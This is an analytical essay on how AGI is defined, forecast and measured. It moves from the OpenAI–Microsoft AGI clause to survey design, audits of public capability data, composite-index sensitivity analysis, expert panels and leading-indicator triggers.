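OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had met the economic definition of AGI in its charter, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system, so the decision could deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology. The board had no published test for whether a system met the definition.

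In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a later agreement had added a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that this could take many years, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Profit, like revenue, is easy to count but a weak proxy for general intelligence.

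In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) listed what depended on AGI under the new terms:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
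- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, limits on computing power would apply, so the agreement also used compute as a proxy.

OpenAI paid Microsoft part of its revenue and stood to gain from an early verdict that AGI had been reached, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. An independent panel was fairer than letting OpenAI decide alone. But experts with no financial interest can still disagree about what AGI means, and the public announcement did not define it.

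The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause. Greg Brockman's remark in September about AGI's arrival therefore had no effect on either company's payments. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI and asked the panel to end the revenue share.

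By then the companies had tried judging AGI directly, using profit as a proxy for it, and replacing it with calendar dates. Dates leave nothing to argue about, but the agreement no longer keeps AGI outside the commercial terms, which was the purpose of the original clause.

### Separating facts from meanings

Forecasters who want to predict AGI can't avoid the dispute over what the term means. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree even on the year AGI arrived. Two people can disagree about the year because they expect different things to happen, or because they use the term differently.

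Most comparisons of forecasts can't separate these reasons. FutureSearch, for example, compared several forecasters under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, and admitted that the definition didn't quite fit some of them.

A better method is to ask the same people about several precisely defined events, as well as about "AGI" in their own sense of the word. Suppose three forecasters give these probabilities for 2035:

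| Event by 2035 | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", with no definition | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| AI can do all office work as well as professionals | 80% | 78% | 30% |
| AI can do all office work and all physical work | 32% | 30% | 12% |

Ana and Ben expect almost the same future, but they seem to disagree about AGI because Ana uses the word for office work alone and Ben includes physical work. Ana and Carla use the word in the same way and disagree about what will happen. Ben and Carla disagree widely about office work but give the same answer about AGI, so a survey with only that question would count them as agreeing.

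Answering several questions can change people's answers, for instance if they adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. Researchers should therefore vary the order and give some people only one of the questions. They can also ask people to explain combinations that look inconsistent. Someone who put "every task" in 2047 and "every occupation" in 2116 could say whether they had a reason for the gap or had read the questions differently. For events that only a later panel can judge, titotal recommends asking directly how likely the event is and adding separate questions that can be scored.

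The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows part of this comparison, because its panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 for those tasks and 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster said 2028 and 2047. Changing the event moved each group's date by about 20 years, while the two groups differed by only two or three years on either event.

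Wording is a less convincing explanation for the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project. In November, the project gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. The institute's experts, who answered six months earlier, implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI described by the project would meet most of the institute's definition, though it might cost too much, stay inside a company or fail to persuade the panel. Some of the institute's experts may also have changed their minds since they answered. If both groups answered both questions today, the remaining difference between their answers to each question would mostly reflect disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

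## How should an index report what it cannot measure?

Survey researchers can ask people what they mean by AGI, but index-makers have to rely on public evidence, which is scarcer than the number of published trend lines suggests. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, but audited the records instead after finding that they couldn't support the analysis.

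### What the public record contains

The audit covers 62 AI systems and runs to 12 August 2026. Costa found training compute estimates for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. Measuring how capability depends on training compute requires both figures for the same system.

The gaps differ between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. Developers choose whether to disclose compute, so an analyst can't assume that the missing figures resemble the known ones. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that no statistical test can show whether a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself.

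Measuring horizons for some of the open-weight systems, whose compute is already known, would give analysts far more than seven systems to study. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of these systems repeatedly. However, the relationship between compute and horizon might be different for the best closed models.

Most of the evidence also comes from METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results Costa counted. Those 52 appear to be a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, and METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would leave METR with 26 of 45 results (58%), so a fault in its tasks would still affect more than half of the evidence.

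Benchmarks also change, so tracking progress from one version to the next requires converting old scores into new ones, using systems tested on both. Seven systems were tested on both the original METR suite and the enlarged one of January 2026. Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. This would shorten METR's old doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days that METR published for the new suite.

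With only seven systems, however, a stretch in the scale must be about 25% or more for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems, if they were as noisy and spread out as these seven. An undetected 10% stretch would shift a forecast date that is four years away by more than four months.

Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems. The estimated stretch was 0.98 with scores in log-odds, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages. So whether the new test stretches the old scale depends on the units.

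Costa chose the 62 systems partly for the compute analysis and lists four known systems that the audit leaves out. A collection with more results from other testers would have given METR a smaller share. The lack of compute figures for recent closed systems is harder to attribute to the selection, since choosing different systems would not make companies disclose more.

Costa proposes that forecasters publish more about each forecast: the target, the version of the benchmark and how it links to earlier versions, the exact model and software used, the systems for which both quantities are known, and how far the sources depend on one another. They should also decide in advance how they will test the forecast against later results. This would let readers distinguish what was measured from what was extrapolated, though it would not measure a missing ability.

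### A total with a sensitivity analysis

Many index-makers will still want to publish one number. The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for doing so, from defining the concept to presenting the result, and observes that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The seventh step is to show how much the number depends on its makers' choices. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, who were among the handbook's main contributors, had recommended this for composite indicators in 2005. The procedure is as follows:

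1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to put the indicators on a common scale, and how to weight and combine them.
2. Give each option a probability. A random draw might then pick one of three ways of combining the indicators, or leave one indicator out.
3. Recalculate the index many times with all the choices varying together, because some of them matter only in combination.
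4. Report the range of ranks for each country (or AI system), and the average number of places by which they move from the published ranking.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The handbook's running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th of 23 countries under an arithmetic mean and 16th under a geometric mean. South Korea has many patents but low scores on internet use and income from licences, and low scores reduce a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one.

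To see what the last step adds, suppose an index of research ability has three components, each scored out of 100. System A scores 90 for running experiments, 80 for analysing the results and 20 for choosing what to investigate. System B scores 60, 60 and 55. The scores for choosing come from a small panel, so the index's makers are unsure whether to include them. They are also unsure which kind of average to use.

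| | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Include the panel's scores | A leads by 5 | B leads by 6 |
| Leave them out | A leads by 25 | A leads by 25 |

If all four versions are equally likely, whether the panel's scores are included accounts for 92% of the variance in A's lead. The kind of average accounts for 4%, and the remaining 4% arises because the average matters only when those scores are included. The makers therefore have more to gain from hiring extra raters than from debating which average to use.

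A leads in three of the four versions. The versions are partly different definitions of research ability, and the equal probabilities were only a way of exploring them, so this result doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that A is the better researcher. Readers would make the same mistake if they took a published range of ranks for a confidence interval.

The procedure's larger limitation is that it can vary only components that have scores. The handbook describes several ways to fill gaps when a few countries lack a figure, but it also quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin's warning that the idea is "both seductive and dangerous". These methods need existing scores to work from, so they cannot help with an ability that nobody has scored for any system. This is why the index-maker in the earlier research example needed ratings for at least a sample of systems before deciding to leave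 those ratings out.

Makers can still report how large a difference in the missing ability would overturn their ranking. Suppose one system leads by L points on the measured part, and the missing ability deserves a share w of the total. The other system comes out ahead if it is better at the missing ability by more than

L(1 − w) / w

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 174 to 169. Imagine that research judgement could be scored on the same scale and added to the index:

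| Weight of research judgement | Lead in judgement that would put Astra ahead |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 45 points |
| 25% | More than 15 points |
| 50% | More than 5 points |

A reader can judge whether 15 points is a lot by looking at how much the gap between models varies across other skills. In Epoch AI's split by skill, the gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by five points between the overall score and software engineering. With judgement weighted at 25%, Astra would have to go from five points behind to 15 ahead, a change of 20 points, to catch up. The ranking therefore looks fairly safe at that weight if the gap changes about as much for judgement as it does for software engineering. Nobody knows whether it does, but the assumption is visible, and a reader who disagrees can use another number.

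The same approach works for trends. If the measured part of an index rises by 10 points a year and an unmeasured ability with a quarter of the weight doesn't improve, the full index rises by only 7.5. Publishing both figures would show readers how much of the trend depends on the unmeasured ability improving as fast as the rest.

### Separate indicators without a total

Some statisticians would report the separate indicators without combining them into a total. The handbook calls them "non-aggregators" and says their main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. "Aggregators" reply that a single score can capture something real and that it gets the attention of journalists and policymakers.

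The economist Martin Ravallion used the term "mashup index" for a composite index whose producer is free to choose most of its design because theory and established practice offer little guidance. He asked the makers of such indices to explain the trade-offs in them and to label them with clearer warnings.

Weights create trade-offs that few index makers would defend if they had to write them down. In the handbook's example, equal weights in the Technology Achievement Index let a 2% rise in electricity consumption offset a 2% loss in university enrolment. Capability indices have the same problem, as the reweighted versions of the AGI score showed.

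Costa also opposes combining everything into one "AGI score", and sorts the possible measurements into 16 kinds with different strengths. Records of human preference votes go back years, but the votes depend on who is asking the questions. Field experiments measure real productivity, though it is hard to attribute the result to one model. Tests of dangerous capabilities can matter greatly to a decision even if their scores don't rise with general capability. An average of such different measurements would have no clear meaning.

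Some reports already present results separately. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use nine separate scales, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in areas that matter to national security and public safety.

A table can include a row without a score for an ability that nobody can measure, such as "choosing research questions: no accepted test." Readers can then see what is missing where they would look for the score. A total can't show this, because it looks the same, and just as precise, when a component is missing.

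The usual objection to reporting indicators separately, without a total, is that readers will make their own. To choose between systems, they have to decide which indicators matter more, unless one system leads on all of them. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of five unrelated indicators, one or the other will lead on all five only about 6% of the time. Real scores tend to rise together, so clear wins are more common than that, but the leading models often each lead on some indicators. A hurried reader may simply count the rows each model wins, which gives every filled row the same weight and ignores the row left empty for what the index can't measure. The OECD defends composite indices as much easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but admits that users often misread them when the makers don't explain how they work.

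An index can also count wins deliberately. The handbook describes a method that compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one does better. A large win on one indicator can't make up for losses on several others, and the makers don't need to put the indicators on a common scale. The method also makes it easy to see how a missing ability could change the result. If one system leads another on six of eight equally weighted indicators, a ninth could not reverse the result, but if each leads on four, the ninth would decide it.

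However, the method ignores the size of each win and may produce no ranking. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on mathematics and C, A, B on judgement. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three tests.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the separate scores next to any total, include empty rows for what could not be measured, and let readers change the weights. This takes more space than a single number and won't stop newspapers from printing only the total.

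### A panel's probability and its spread

Q16, a public benefit corporation, planned to have a panel of volunteers answer concrete questions every quarter about what had changed. The volunteers would have expertise in areas such as AI evaluation, safety and policy. Q16 would turn their answers into a figure between 0 and 1 that expresses the panel's belief about how close AI is to a defined threshold, and publish it with the spread of opinion. It scheduled a practice round for September 2026 and the first full assessment for October.

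A panel can consider abilities that have no benchmark. A researcher who has spent six months watching models choose poor experiments can lower their estimate without waiting for a test. Publishing the spread of estimates also shows how much the members disagree, which most indices do not report.

But the spread doesn't show why people differ. Suppose half of the panel answers 0.2 because they think the threshold requires good research judgement, and the other half answers 0.8 because they think it doesn't. If Q16 then rewrote the definition to leave judgement out, the whole panel might answer 0.8. The median would rise and the spread would vanish, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Q16's founder has conceded that the definition of the threshold carries the same risk to construct validity as other measures of capability, one level higher up, and that Q16 had not solved this problem.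 As with surveys, asking for the chance under each definition would partly separate disagreement about the definition from disagreement about AI.

A headline figure between 0 and 1 can also mislead, because readers may take a 60% belief that AI has reached a threshold to mean that AI has come 60% of the way there.

Changes from quarter to quarter also need careful interpretation, because volunteers come and go. Suppose a panel has 20 members whose answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. If a completely new panel of 20 answered the following quarter, the difference between the two medians would have a standard error of about 0.1, even if expert opinion had not changed. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 could therefore easily be due to chance. Keeping the same members, or publishing the change among people who answered both times, would remove much of this noise.

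### Repeating a finding on several indices

A researcher can check whether a conclusion holds when the index changes, without deciding which index is right. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) does this in a study of academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It measures how far the models in those papers lagged behind the best AI available at the time.

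For each of 12,668 papers, one study compared the best model the paper had tested with the best model then on the market, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it widened by about four points a year. The study also looked at papers whose model had a stronger "sibling", a better model from the same family that came out within 90 days of it and was already available for the test.

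They then repeated the calculations on two other scales, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Chatbot Arena's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers.

| Finding | Epoch index | Arena Elo | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap to the best model | 10.45 | 94 | Positive |
| Growth in the gap per year | 4.1 | 29 | Positive |
| Median gap to a stronger sibling | 12.63 | 112 | Zero |

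The gap to the best model is positive and growing on all three scales. The gap to a stronger sibling disappears on the Artificial Analysis index, for reasons Gringras and Salahshoor could not identify. This matters because Epoch AI's index could not test whether that gap exists. A paper counted only if the sibling scored higher on that index, so the gap had to be positive.

The sibling result is also sensitive to a one-day change in GPT-4's recorded date. Of the 4,014 papers behind it, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts the two models 91 days apart, so the pair no longer qualifies and the median gap falls from 12.63 points to 8.54.

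Comparing versions of an index can't expose an error they all share. Most papers don't give a test date, so the study assumed one 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year before publication. Among papers that did give a date, it was 3.52. The finding that academic papers lag behind is solid, but the size of the lag depends heavily on an assumption unrelated to the choice of index.

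Agreement between the three scales is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Across the 53 models that have both an Epoch score and an Arena rating, the correlation is 0.93, so most conclusions that hold on one are likely to hold on the other. None of the three scales directly scores research judgement or learning on the job. If all three show one model ahead, a reader can be more confident that the lead doesn't depend on one organisation's choice of tests, but has learned almost nothing new about the abilities that all three leave out.

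### Watching for change

Indices usually appear at intervals, so they can go out of date between editions. If the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, an annual report could understate it by a factor of ten just before the next one appears. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, describes progress as outpacing the evaluations built to measure it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends following several leading indicators in real time to notice a sudden break quickly. It suggests time horizons, benchmarks whose questions stay private, and AI researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them. It argues that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure.

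Following many indicators also produces false alarms. Suppose a monitoring body watches ten unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of signalling a break in any quarter when nothing has happened. At least one will give a false alarm in 40% of quarters. If the body waits for two signals in the same quarter, false alarms fall to about 9% of quarters. This calculation assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated, which Costa's audit gives reason to doubt. Several indicators that all use METR's tasks could go wrong together.

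Sarma and colleagues also want decision-makers to agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans. They give two examples that would call for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines:

- AI can complete software engineering projects of several weeks on its own.
- More than half of AI research is substantially automated.

A trigger like this is an observable event that would make it unwise to keep assuming the missing abilities are far away, though it doesn't measure them. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand makes it harder to explain away.

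Both triggers need tighter wording, though. By Redwood Research's estimate for easy-to-check software projects, AI had met the first condition in March 2026, but the horizon reported for recent models on METR's November suite is still too short to meet it. The second condition depends on how people count research. OpenAI's agents had success rates from 25% to 79% on different kinds of work, so their average could be above or below 50% depending on whether it is taken over tasks, taken over working hours or weighted by scientific importance. A usable trigger would specify the tasks, the required success rate, how much human help is allowed and who decides whether AI has met it.

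AI companies have the best information on the second trigger. Sarma and colleagues call AI's speeding up of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and they want companies to track it in a standard format that could be shared if coordination became necessary. They expect individual companies to hesitate, because publishing such figures could help competitors or attract regulators. They therefore suggest joint voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

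A common format would let outsiders compare two companies' figures, which they can't do now with Anthropic's staff polls and OpenAI's completion rates. But developers have been disclosing less in general. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models. Its average fell from 58 to 40 over the two most recent rounds.
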